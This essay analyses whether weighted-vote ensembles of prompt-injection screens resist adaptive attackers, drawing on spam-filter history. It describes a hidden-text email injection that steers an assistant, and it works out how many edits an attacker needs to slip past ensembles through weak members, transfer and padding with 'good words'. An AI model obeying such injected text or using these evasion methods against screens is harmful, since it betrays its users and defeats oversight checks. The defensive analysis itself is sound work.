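# Weighted voting ensembles as screens for prompt injection, judged against the record of spam and phishing filters

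## What is being screened, and how classifiers vote

A prompt-injection screen is a classifier that a developer places in front of a language model to sort texts into attacks and harmless ones. Some developers run several classifiers on each text and combine the results by a weighted vote, in which some classifiers count for more than others. Email filters have long done something similar. SpamAssassin, a spam filter from 2001, adds up points from many separate tests. The question is whether a weighted vote stops an attacker who adapts to it better than its strongest classifier would alone, at the same rate of false alarms.

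The two kinds of filter now sometimes screen the same message. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, described phishing emails that the security firm Barracuda had found. The emails contained hidden instructions and were meant to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose a woman asks an email assistant to summarise her unread mail. One message, from a stranger, has a line below the signature, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to list the message first and mark it urgent. The assistant does so. This does little harm, but the stranger had no right to give the assistant orders. The line is a prompt injection, meaning text from an outside party, often hidden in a document or email, that makes a model follow that party's instructions. A different line might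 have made the assistant forward private mail to the stranger. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, often returns to this case (*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) collects his posts on the subject).

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical case as having three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on the user's behalf, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority over the agent, but text in it steers what the agent does.

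They can do so because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with an older attack in which attackers smuggled commands into databases as data. Programmers learned to pass commands and data separately, so that the database could never run the data as a command. A language model has no such enforced boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. In a study quoted by Willison (2026), researchers changed the style of attack texts without changing what they meant to a human reader, and average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. So style, and not only source or meaning, affects whether a model follows a passage as an instruction.

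In a jailbreak the attacker is the user. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to give output that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the line in the same place: the main user of the system mounts a jailbreak, while a third party mounts an indirect prompt injection, and the user is often the one whom the injection harms. (Usage varies. NIST also has a category of "direct" prompt injection, for instructions that users type themselves. In what follows, prompt injection always means the third-party kind.)

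The difference matters for a screen because the two attacks need not look alike. A jailbreak usually asks for something forbidden, even if the user disguises it. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding the latest sales figures, and be an attack only because the wrong person wrote it. Willison warns developers that a product trained on jailbreaks may let such requests through. Good results against one kind of attack are weak evidence that a screen will catch the other.

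### Where a screen sits

*SoK*, a survey of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates screens that check the input before the model runs from those that check the response before the user receives it. In the email example, an input screen would check the stranger's message before the assistant read it. The screen may be a small classifier trained for this one task or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is an attack.

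The developer decides what happens after a flag. The system may withhold the text from the model, end the conversation, or log the event for a person to review. Mistakes do some harm in every case. For example, if the screen flags a real message from the woman's landlord, her summary may leave it out.

A screen should be only one part of the defence. NIST describes such detectors as a supplementary layer and notes that they are themselves open to attack. David C advises putting more effort into limiting what the system can do after an injection succeeds, and being wary of any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection. The narrower purpose of a screen is to make attacks rarer or harder to carry out, and a vote has to do this better than a single classifier.

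### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, commonly between 0 (surely harmless) and 1 (surely an attack). The developer picks a threshold, and the screen flags every text whose score exceeds it. Imagine a screen that has processed 1,000 texts, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 18 | 882 | 900 |
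| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of attacks that the screen lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 18 out of 900, or 2%. Many papers use another pair of measures. Recall is the share of attacks that the screen catches (80%), so it is simply the miss rate subtracted from 100%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks, here 80 out of 98, or 82%. F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

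F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this screen it comes to 81%.

Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are in the test set. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were attacks, the same screen, with the same miss rate and false-alarm rate, would catch 8 of them and raise about 20 false alarms. Precision would drop to 29% and F1 to 42%. An F1 score from a test set rich in attacks therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms there will be for each real attack in ordinary traffic.

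The threshold also affects the comparison. Lowering any screen's threshold catches more attacks and flags more harmless texts too. If a vote catches more attacks than its strongest member but also raises more false alarms, the developer might have got the same result by lowering that member's threshold, without running the others. The comparison therefore has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed.

### Four ways to count votes

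Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, give the weighted vote in its standard form. All the members score the text in parallel. Write s₁ for the first member's score and w₁ for its weight, and so on up to the last member, n, with weights that add up to 1. The screen flags the text if

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ > t

where t is the threshold. The developer chooses the weights and the threshold, usually by trying many combinations on texts with known answers.

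For example, an ensemble might have three members, A, B and C, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.45. Each member returns 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless text. If A returns 1 while B and C return 0, the weighted sum is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold, so the weighted vote flags the text. A flag-if-any rule also flags it, because one member is enough. A majority vote, which requires more than half the members, lets it through, as does a unanimous rule, which requires all three.

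Verdicts don't show how sure each member was, so using scores instead can change the outcome. Suppose A had scored the text at 0.6, barely enough to count as an attack, with B at 0.4 and C at 0.1. The sum is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.44, so the text passes the weighted vote after all.

With plain verdicts, the other three rules are special cases of the weighted vote. If three members each have a weight of one third, a threshold of 0.2 produces flag-if-any, 0.5 produces the majority vote and 0.9 produces the unanimous rule. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the threshold still at 0.45, A's verdict alone decides every case, since B and C together reach only 0.4. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a rule different from any of these, which flags the text if A does or if B and C both do. Le and colleagues point out that very different-looking weights can amount to the same decision rule when the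 members' scores take only a few values.

### Why combining classifiers usually helps

The usual argument for voting depends on the classifiers making mistakes on different texts, so that when one is wrong, the others tend to be right. Le and colleagues tried voting to detect prompt attacks because earlier studies had found that it improved other classifiers, including network threat detectors.

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Let all three members have the error rates from the table above, a 20% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and let their errors be independent, so that a miss by A makes a miss by B neither more nor less likely. A majority vote then misses an attack only when at least two members miss it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The same reasoning gives the other figures:

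| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One member alone | 20% | 2% |
| Weighted vote (0.5, 0.3, 0.2; threshold 0.45) | 7.2% | 2.04% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| Flag-if-any | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Unanimous | 48.8% | under 0.001% |

Flag-if-any and the unanimous rule mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, while the majority vote reduces both. The weighted vote has nearly the same false-alarm rate as a single member and misses about a third as many attacks. That would be enough to justify using it if real members behaved like this and attackers sent their texts at random.

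### What an adaptive attacker changes

An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defence in use instead of sending texts at random. A miss rate of 7.2% is an average over some collection of attacks, but an adaptive attacker needs only one text that the screen misses and can search for it.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can send ten unrelated attacks, each with a 7.2% chance of passing the weighted vote, and get at least one through about 53% of the time. Against a single member with a 20% miss rate, the figure is 89%, so the vote helps, but far less than one would expect from the table. An attacker who can see which changes lower the score, and keeps those changes, should need fewer tries.

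Errors that looked independent on a fixed collection may also coincide once an attacker searches for a disguise that fools every member at once. Classifiers trained on similar examples may already share weaknesses. An attack is said to transfer when it is made against one classifier and also succeeds against another. NIST reports that some attacks on language models transfer well enough for attackers to prepare them on a freely downloadable model and use them on a closed one. If a single disguise fools A, B and C, no way of counting their votes will catch it. Whether a vote still beats its strongest member therefore depends on how much of their weakness the members share.

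How researchers test a screen therefore matters. In a static test, they run it on a fixed set of attacks that nobody made against that screen. In an adaptive test, the attackers know or probe the defence and revise their attempts. Attacks can succeed far more often in an adaptive test. Willison reports on *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and thirteen co-authors, who used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original reports gave attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

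A static test still measures false alarms properly, because people who write harmless emails are not trying to get past the screen. It also shows how well the screen stops attackers who reuse old material, but it cannot show that a vote keeps its advantage against attackers who adapt to it. Adaptive results need care as well. Hong and colleagues stress that a defence's attack success rate varies with the model under attack, the attacker's access, the sample of prompts and how success is judged.

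Attackers have different degrees of access to a classifier. An attacker with open (white-box) access has the classifier itself, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which changes to a text will lower its score. An attacker with query (black-box) access can only submit texts and see what comes back. Some attackers have access between these two, and might know the design but not the parameters, or might see some internal signal. Query access also varies, because an attacker learns more from a reply that includes a score than from a yes or no, and a cap on queries limits how many texts the attacker can try.

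The stranger who emailed the woman's assistant may have had less access than any of these, with no reply to show whether the message got through. But if the developer built the screen from public classifiers, the stranger can download the same ones and practise on them for as long as necessary. Access also determines whether an attacker can work on the voting members separately. Someone who sees only the combined verdict cannot tell which member flagged the message, but someone who has copies of all three and knows the weights can work out which members to fool and ignore the rest.

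## When a weighted vote is harder to evade than its strongest member

An attacker can evade a weighted vote by fooling only some of its members, and the weights and the threshold determine which ones are enough.

### The evasion condition

If each member votes only "attack" or "not attack", an attack passes when the members voting "attack" have a combined weight of no more than the threshold t. The weights add up to 1, so the attacker must fool members with a combined weight of at least 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.5, that is half the weight, and the attacker will look for the easiest group to fool with at least that much weight.

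Suppose one member is much better than the others, and the developer wants the vote to catch everything that this member catches. That is certain only if the member's weight alone exceeds the threshold t. Otherwise an attacker who fools all the other members gets through even when the strong member votes "attack". If its weight does exceed t, the vote flags every text the member flags, including harmless ones, so it has all of that member's false alarms and may add more.

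The guarantee is weaker when members return scores. If a member with a weight of 0.6 scores a text at 0.8 and the others score it at 0, the total is 0.48, and the text passes a threshold of 0.5. To flag a text alone, that member needs a score above 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. An attacker can therefore get through by lowering the strong member's score below that level, even if the score still indicates an injection.

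### What evasion costs

Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with a threshold of 0.5. For some attack text, the attacker needs 12 edits to fool A, 3 to fool B and 2 to fool C. No single weight exceeds 0.5 but any two together do, so this is a majority vote despite the uneven weights.

The attacker can ignore A and fool only B and C, which leaves just 0.40 of the weight voting "attack". That takes 5 edits if B and C need separate changes, or 3 if the same edits fool both, whereas evading A alone would take 12. Because the developer let two weak members outvote a strong one, the screen is much easier to evade than A would be on its own.

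Under a flag-if-any rule, the attacker must fool all three members. This takes 17 edits if each member requires separate ones, or 12 if the edits that fool A also fool B and C.

If the weights are instead 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, A's weight alone exceeds the threshold, while B and C together reach only 0.40. The vote therefore always matches A's verdict, and evading it takes 12 edits, the same number as evading A alone.

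The weights in the earlier example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a threshold of 0.45) do better because the attacker has to fool both A and one of the others.

| Screen | Edits needed, separate changes | Edits needed, full transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 12 | 12 |
| Weights 0.40, 0.35, 0.25; threshold 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Weights 0.60, 0.25, 0.15; threshold 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.20; threshold 0.45 | 14 | 12 |
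| Flag-if-any | 17 | 12 |

With full transfer, no rule costs more than 12. Fooling a group of members then costs as much as fooling the hardest one in it, so no vote can be harder to evade than its strongest member. Any advantage over A has to come from edits that fool one member and leave another unaffected. (Edits can also work against each other. If a change that fools B raises C's score, fooling both may cost more than the sum.)

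A majority vote can still be harder to evade than its strongest member if the members are close in strength. If evading three members takes 12, 10 and 9 edits, an attacker who needs separate edits for each must make 19 to evade the two weakest. If the edits transfer fully between members, 10 are enough, which is again fewer than the strongest member alone requires.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) derive a related result for AEGIS, a prompt-injection detector in which classifiers attached to different layers of one language model vote. If k layers must change their verdicts to change the outcome, the smallest change that could do it is the k-th smallest of the changes required to flip each layer alone. They state this for changes that turn a harmless text into a false alarm, but the arithmetic for evasion is the same. In the example above, k is 2, and the second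 smallest of 2, 3 and 12 is 3, the figure for full transfer. Chen and colleagues present their result as exact, but it is better read as a minimum because, as they observe, one change rarely works on several layers at once.

### Independence is not enough

The discussion so far has been about an attacker working on one text. The same problem appears when we count misses over a large set of attacks, even if the ensemble members' errors are independent.

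There is a theorem that seems to promise otherwise. *Rashomon sets* are collections of different models that do about equally well on the same task, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows that if such models fail independently, a majority vote's failure rate falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. But those models are roughly equals. Suppose instead that A misses 10% of attacks while B and C each miss 30%, all independently. An equal-weight majority misses an attack in four cases:

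| Members that miss | Calculation | Share of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B only | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 2.1% |
| A and C only | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 2.1% |
| B and C only | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 8.1% |
| All three | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.9% |
| Total | | 13.2% |

The majority vote does worse than A alone. Most of its misses are attacks that A caught but the other two members missed. A rule that flags an input if any member flags it misses only the 0.9% of attacks that all three miss.

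Flag-if-any misses fewer attacks than the majority vote but raises more false alarms. If each member flags 1% of harmless texts, again independently, the majority vote flags about 0.03% of them and flag-if-any about 3%. Given this hundredfold difference, comparing miss rates alone is not enough to tell which rule is better.

### Comparing rules at the same false-alarm rate

Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* works through the same difficulty for identity checks. In its example, a strong test wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 genuine users, while a weaker test makes each error 1 time in 100. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. Combining the tests produces 1,100 errors, whether the system accepts people who pass either test or only those who pass both, because one kind of error almost disappears but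 the other grows by more. Daugman recommends shifting the weaker test's threshold before combining the two.

The same remedy can work for a majority vote. The vote's false-alarm rate is only 0.03%, compared with 1% for A, so the developer can lower every member's threshold. If false alarms are independent, each member can flag about 5.9% of harmless texts before the majority's rate reaches 1%. Under a flag-if-any rule, the developer must instead raise the thresholds until each member flags only about 0.33% of harmless texts to keep the combined rate at 1%.

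How much this changes the misses depends on how far apart each member's scores for attacks and harmless texts are. As an illustration, assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width and that errors stay independent:

| Screen | Each member's false-alarm rate | Screen's false-alarm rate | Screen's miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Majority, thresholds unchanged | 1% | 0.03% | 13.2% |
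| Flag-if-any, thresholds unchanged | 1% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Majority, thresholds reset | 5.9% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Flag-if-any, thresholds reset | 0.33% | 1% | 3.7% |

Both votes now beat A, and the majority vote, which had looked worst, misses the fewest attacks. Different assumptions would change the numbers and perhaps the order, but the table shows that a poor result at unchanged thresholds is no reason to reject a majority vote.

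Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning in AEGIS. They derive an upper limit on the vote's false-alarm rate that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, provided the share of layers needed for a flag is larger than each layer's own false-alarm rate. If ten layers each flag 10% of harmless texts and half of them must agree for a flag, the limit is about 4%. This lets each layer use a looser threshold and catch more attacks. The derivation assumes that the layers raise false alarms nearly independently, and if they don't, the thresholds can't be loosened as much.

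Resetting thresholds also changes how many edits an attacker needs, since a looser threshold means the attacker has to lower a member's score further. If the reset raised the number from 3 to 7 for B and from 2 to 6 for C, evading both separately would take 13 edits, one more than A alone required at its original setting. With full transfer, it would take only 7. Under the flag-if-any rule, the reset makes evasion easier instead. If the stricter thresholds cut the number for A from 12 to 9, an attacker with full transfer could get past all three members with 9 edits, so adding B and C would have weakened the screen at a fixed false-alarm rate.

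### Members that miss the same attacks

All the figures in the tables above assume that the classifiers err independently, which real classifiers often do not. If B and C always missed the same attacks, they would cast the same vote on every attack, and the majority vote at its original thresholds would miss 30% of attacks instead of 13.2%.

For two members that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

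p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Independence makes ρ zero and leaves only the product. This joint miss rate is the miss rate of a two-member flag-if-any rule.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two screens miss the same actions when checking what an AI agent proposes to do, such as deleting a database, before it runs. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that a screen ought to block. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. By Yang's measure, the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. When one of the judges was paired with a set of 174 hand-written pattern-matching rules, their misses were much closer to independent. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and 1.3% got past both the rules and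 the judge, against a predicted 1.4%.

A different kind of member can therefore add more to a vote than a second judge, but only if it is also competent. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions they did not target. Yang also tried adding a pack of rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' own miss rate by about a fifth but caught nothing that the judges had let through together, so a member's miss rate alone is a poor guide to what it will add to a vote. No attacker adapted to any of these screens, so the near-independence of rules and judges has been shown only on a fixed collection.

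Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, which is some reason to mix suppliers. But it also found more overlap between models that are individually accurate. In Yang's test, a judge from another company, DeepSeek, shared misses with the other judges about as much as judges from one company did with each other.

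NIST's *Studies of Biometric Fusion* reports a similar contrast in biometrics. At a fixed rate of wrongly accepted people, combining a fingerprint with a face cut wrongful rejections by 64–85%, while running different algorithms on the same data cut them by only 8–33%. Running several classifiers on the same email is more like the second case.

False alarms overlap too. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven jailbreak defences separately on harmless prompts and counted the refusals. At least one defence caused a refusal on 60% of the prompts, compared with the 81% expected if the refusals were independent. This overlap means that flag-if-any raises fewer false alarms than the earlier arithmetic suggests, and that a majority vote has less room to loosen its thresholds. When all seven defences ran together, however, 83% of the prompts were refused, because some defences altered the model's input or instructions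 and caused refusals that none produced alone. Classifiers that only vote would not interact in that way.

They also let an attacker optimise against combined defences, where a block by any one defence stopped the attack. None of the four pairs they tried did better than its stronger member. This is weaker evidence against combining defences than it seems, because most of the defences in those pairs had hardly any effect on this attacker on their own. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against a stack of six, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone. But the stack refused 82% of harmless prompts, while that one defence refused 20%. At equal false-alarm rates, the stack's advantage might well disappear.

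### Combined defences in image recognition

Researchers faced this problem in image recognition long before anyone screened prompts. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one. The attackers had access to everything, including the defences, and made small changes to an image's pixels so that a classifier would mislabel it. The researchers measured how much an attacker had to distort an image to succeed.

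In their most relevant experiment they combined three detectors, designed separately by other researchers, under a flag-if-any rule. The distortion needed rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to notice and nearly as low as the strongest detector required alone. To find out why, they made attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the others:

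| Attack made against | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Transfer was lopsided and far from complete. An attack on either of the first two detectors nearly always also fooled the third, so the third added little to a rule that already included the first two.

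They also tested a defence whose inventors had designed its two parts to complement each other. One part rounds off colours and the other smooths the image. The combination took 23% more distortion to defeat than colour rounding alone on one set of images, but less on another (0.60 against 0.95). The second result is a measured case of a combination weaker than its strongest part, although this defence compared the classifier's outputs on different versions of the image rather than taking a vote.

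Later work found exceptions. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) combined three image classifiers, each already trained to resist attack, by majority vote. The vote classified 57% of attacked images correctly, more than any of the three did alone, even though the researchers developed new attacks specifically against majority votes. All three classifiers were fairly strong, and the gain depended on their having different weaknesses.

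*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a more exact requirement, that no single change to an image should lower every member's confidence in the right answer. That is enough for flag-if-any, at least for small changes. A weighted vote needs more, because an attacker's change only has to work on members holding 1 − t of the weight.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a condition that also accounts for unequal strength. Their system picks one of two classifiers at random for each input rather than taking a vote, but the lesson is similar. Suppose an attacker can fool one classifier on 40% of inputs and the other on 60%. Random choice beats the better classifier only if, on more than 20% of inputs, the attacker can fool each classifier separately but cannot fool both with the same change.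 The wider the gap in strength, the more such inputs the defender needs, and they are scarce because attacks transfer between classifiers.

In principle, a majority vote can be harder to evade than any of its members. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, imagine three classifiers that each label 50 of 100 images correctly and keep doing so under any change up to a certain size. If exactly two of the three are secure in this way on each of 75 images, the vote is secure on all 75. But if all three were secure on the same 25 images and each on 25 more of its own, the vote would be guaranteed secure on only 25, half as many as each member. Mangal and colleagues found the favourable arrangement hard to achieve on realistic image sets.

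### Averaging linear scores

To defeat the three detectors at once, He and colleagues folded them and the image classifier into a single combined function and attacked that. For one common type of member the folding is exact. A linear classifier gives each feature of a text, such as the presence of a word, a fixed number of points and adds them up. Write member i's score as aᵢ·x + bᵢ, where x lists the features of the text, aᵢ the points for each and bᵢ is a constant. The weighted average of n such scores is

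w₁(a₁·x + b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ·x + bₙ) = (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ)·x + (w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ)

The right-hand side is again a list of points and a constant, so the whole ensemble is a single linear classifier. An attacker who knows the combined points can treat the ensemble as that classifier and ignore its members.

That single classifier can still be better than the ones that went into it. Suppose A gives 4 points for the word "urgent" and nothing for "invoice", B does the reverse, and the threshold is 1.5. A text containing both words scores 4 on each member, and removing one word gets it past either. The equal-weight average gives 2 points for each word, so the attacker has to remove both. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that, in general, an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible has to change more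 of them when the points are spread evenly. Bagging, which trains each member on a different random sample of the data, is one way to try to spread them evenly. But a developer could instead train one linear classifier with evenly spread points.

The identity holds only if the developer averages the raw scores. It fails when members return yes or no, or when each converts its score to a probability first. It also doesn't apply to neural classifiers or LLM judges.

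### Weights fitted to old attacks

Developers usually choose weights that work well on attacks they have already collected. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, set out the demanding conditions under which a weighted vote makes the fewest possible errors. The members' outputs must be independent of one another, both among attacks and among harmless texts, and their accuracies must match what the developer assumed.

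Under those conditions, a member that is right with probability p gets a weight proportional to log(p / (1 − p)). For members that are right 99%, 80% and 80% of the time, the weights are about 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At a threshold of 0.5, the first member decides every case. If attackers then find a disguise that makes it no more accurate than chance, the formula would give it a weight of zero, but the deployed ensemble still uses the old weights, so that member still decides every case.

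A filter's accuracy can collapse completely when the type of attack changes. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It blocked all of the 100 prompts that ended in a machine-made string of odd characters, but none of the 100 written in fluent sentences. A guard model, which is a language model trained to recognise harmful requests, blocked 98% of the first set and 96% of the second. A developer who had collected only the first kind of attack would have had reason to give the filter at least as much weight as the guard model. With half the weight on the filter and a threshold of 0.5, the vote could not flag any of the fluent attacks, even if every other member voted to block them.

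Equal weights would not have been safe either. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran their defences on one shared set of 800 fluent attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the filter blocked none, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, blocked 30. An equal-weight majority of these three would have blocked at most 30, because the guard model would have needed the probe's vote each time. The majority would also have raised fewer false alarms than the guard model, so the two are not directly comparable, but resetting the thresholds would have to raise the majority's block rate by more than 94 percentage points to match the guard model's.

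## How spam and phishing filters were evaded

Spam filters were among the first security tools to use machine learning and therefore, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to come under attack. How easily attackers evaded a filter depended a great deal on what they could see of it. Some saw nothing, some saw its yes-or-no verdicts or numerical scores, and some had the whole filter on their own computers.

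### SpamAssassin's points

SpamAssassin runs several hundred small tests on each email. Most tests add points to a total when they match, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total reaches 5.0. In SpamAssassin's published list of scores, with every kind of test switched on, the greeting "Dear friend" adds 2.577 points and a mention of millions of dollars adds 3.247. A message with both gets 5.824 and counts as spam. If the sender drops the greeting, the total falls to 3.247 and the message gets through. A few tests look for signs of legitimate mail and subtract points. A message that has passed only through mail servers the recipient trusts loses one point, which would bring 5.824 down to 4.824, under the threshold.

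This is a weighted vote on plain verdicts, in which each test is a member and its points are its weight. It differs from the standard form only in that the weights don't add up to 1 and some are negative.

A program chooses most of the points SpamAssassin gives each rule by looking for the set that makes the fewest errors on a large collection of mail already labeled as spam or legitimate. The developers used a genetic algorithm for this up to version 3.0.0, then switched to a perceptron, a very simple neural network. They aimed for about one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages.

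SpamAssassin's developers limit the program's choices, though, as they explained in a draft plan for a public contest to find better scores. For version 3.2.0, they let the program set the points of 590 tests and fixed those of another 70 by hand. They also wrote that a test meant to catch spam should never get negative points, even if negative points suit the old mail, because spammers would soon find out and trigger the test on purpose.

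The developers also gave substantial points to some tests that had never matched a message, which they called the "we dare you" rules. The program would have given these tests zero points, as it does any test that matches fewer than 0.01% of messages. Past attacks provide no data for weighting a trick that nobody has tried yet, so a person has to choose the weight.

A third limit is that no single test should get more than 5 points, because the developers don't want one match to mark a message as spam. A spammer therefore doesn't have to evade the most reliable test, as long as the message's other points stay low enough.

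SpamAssassin includes a statistical filter that estimates how likely a message is to be spam, and it treats each range of likelihood as a separate test with its own points. It sometimes gave more points to a message rated about 80% likely to be spam than to one rated 99% likely. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that messages in the top range usually match many other tests as well, so the program could lower the points for that range and prevent some false alarms without missing much spam. But a spammer who avoids the other tests can then get a message through even if the filter rates it 99% likely to be spam, because that rating adds too few points. The developers eventually set these points by hand, although the reason they gave was to avoid confusing users.

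After all this, SpamAssassin's developers still vote on each new set of scores and adjust it before release, according to the project's *Rescore Mass-Check*.

### How a word filter scores a message

The statistical filter inside SpamAssassin is of a type called naive Bayes, which learns from sorted mail which words point to spam. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 paper, write its score as

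log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term compares how common spam and legitimate mail are overall. The sum then adds one term for each word in the message, comparing how often that word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. A word that is commoner in spam adds points, and a word that is commoner in legitimate mail takes them away. (The filter is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another.)

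Here is a toy version with five words, using logarithms to base 2:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pills | 16% | 1% | +4 |
| free | 40% | 10% | +2 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | −2 |
| attached | 5% | 10% | −1 |
| Thursday | 3% | 6% | −1 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and the filter flags any message that scores above 3, or odds of more than 8 to 1 that it is spam. An advertisement containing "free" and "pills" scores 6, or 64 to 1. If the spammer adds a line with "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday", the score falls to 2, or 4 to 1, and the advertisement gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

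In a weighted vote whose members return scores between 0 and 1, one member can't cancel another in this way, because a fooled member can't contribute less than zero. Any member that adds up evidence as this word filter does still has the weakness internally. SpamAssassin also has it in the vote itself, because some of its tests subtract points.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes a direct remedy, which is to allow no feature a negative weight. Nothing a spammer adds to a message can then lower its spam score, so the spammer has to change the spam itself. But such a filter can't use the signs of an honest message to avoid a false alarm.

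### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In the main experiment, a spammer gained 20 units for every message that got through and lost 1 unit for every word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The spammer knew the filter's weights and could work out which disguise needed the fewest added words for each message.

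The filter's designer also knew how difficult each change to a message was for the spammer, and could use this to predict the disguise. For each incoming message, the improved filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer would have changed into that exact message. It then counts the probability of all those originals as evidence of spam. This makes a message more suspicious if it has just enough of the most effective harmless words to pass the old filter.

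Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages:

| What the spammer may change | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding 20 words raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from about 20% to 100%, while the improved filter missed only 19%. The ordinary filter flagged two legitimate messages, and the improved one flagged none, or one when the spammer used synonyms.

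These impressive results depend on the spammer behaving exactly as the designer predicts. Lowd and Meek objected that Dalvi and colleagues assume a spammer who knows everything about the filter and follows a perfect strategy, but doesn't know that the filter has changed. A spammer who did know could choose a disguise that took slightly more effort and that the designer had not predicted.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, and it did not stabilize. Words that the spammer added became common in spam and stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became rare in spam and helped again. The improved filter's performance alternated between two levels, but it beat the ordinary filter in every round.

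### Guessing words and testing them

Lowd and Meek measured what a spammer could do with much less knowledge. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression), on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up points for words, but maximum entropy chooses the points to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both set to a false-alarm rate of 10%, some of which came from users' labelling mistakes, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

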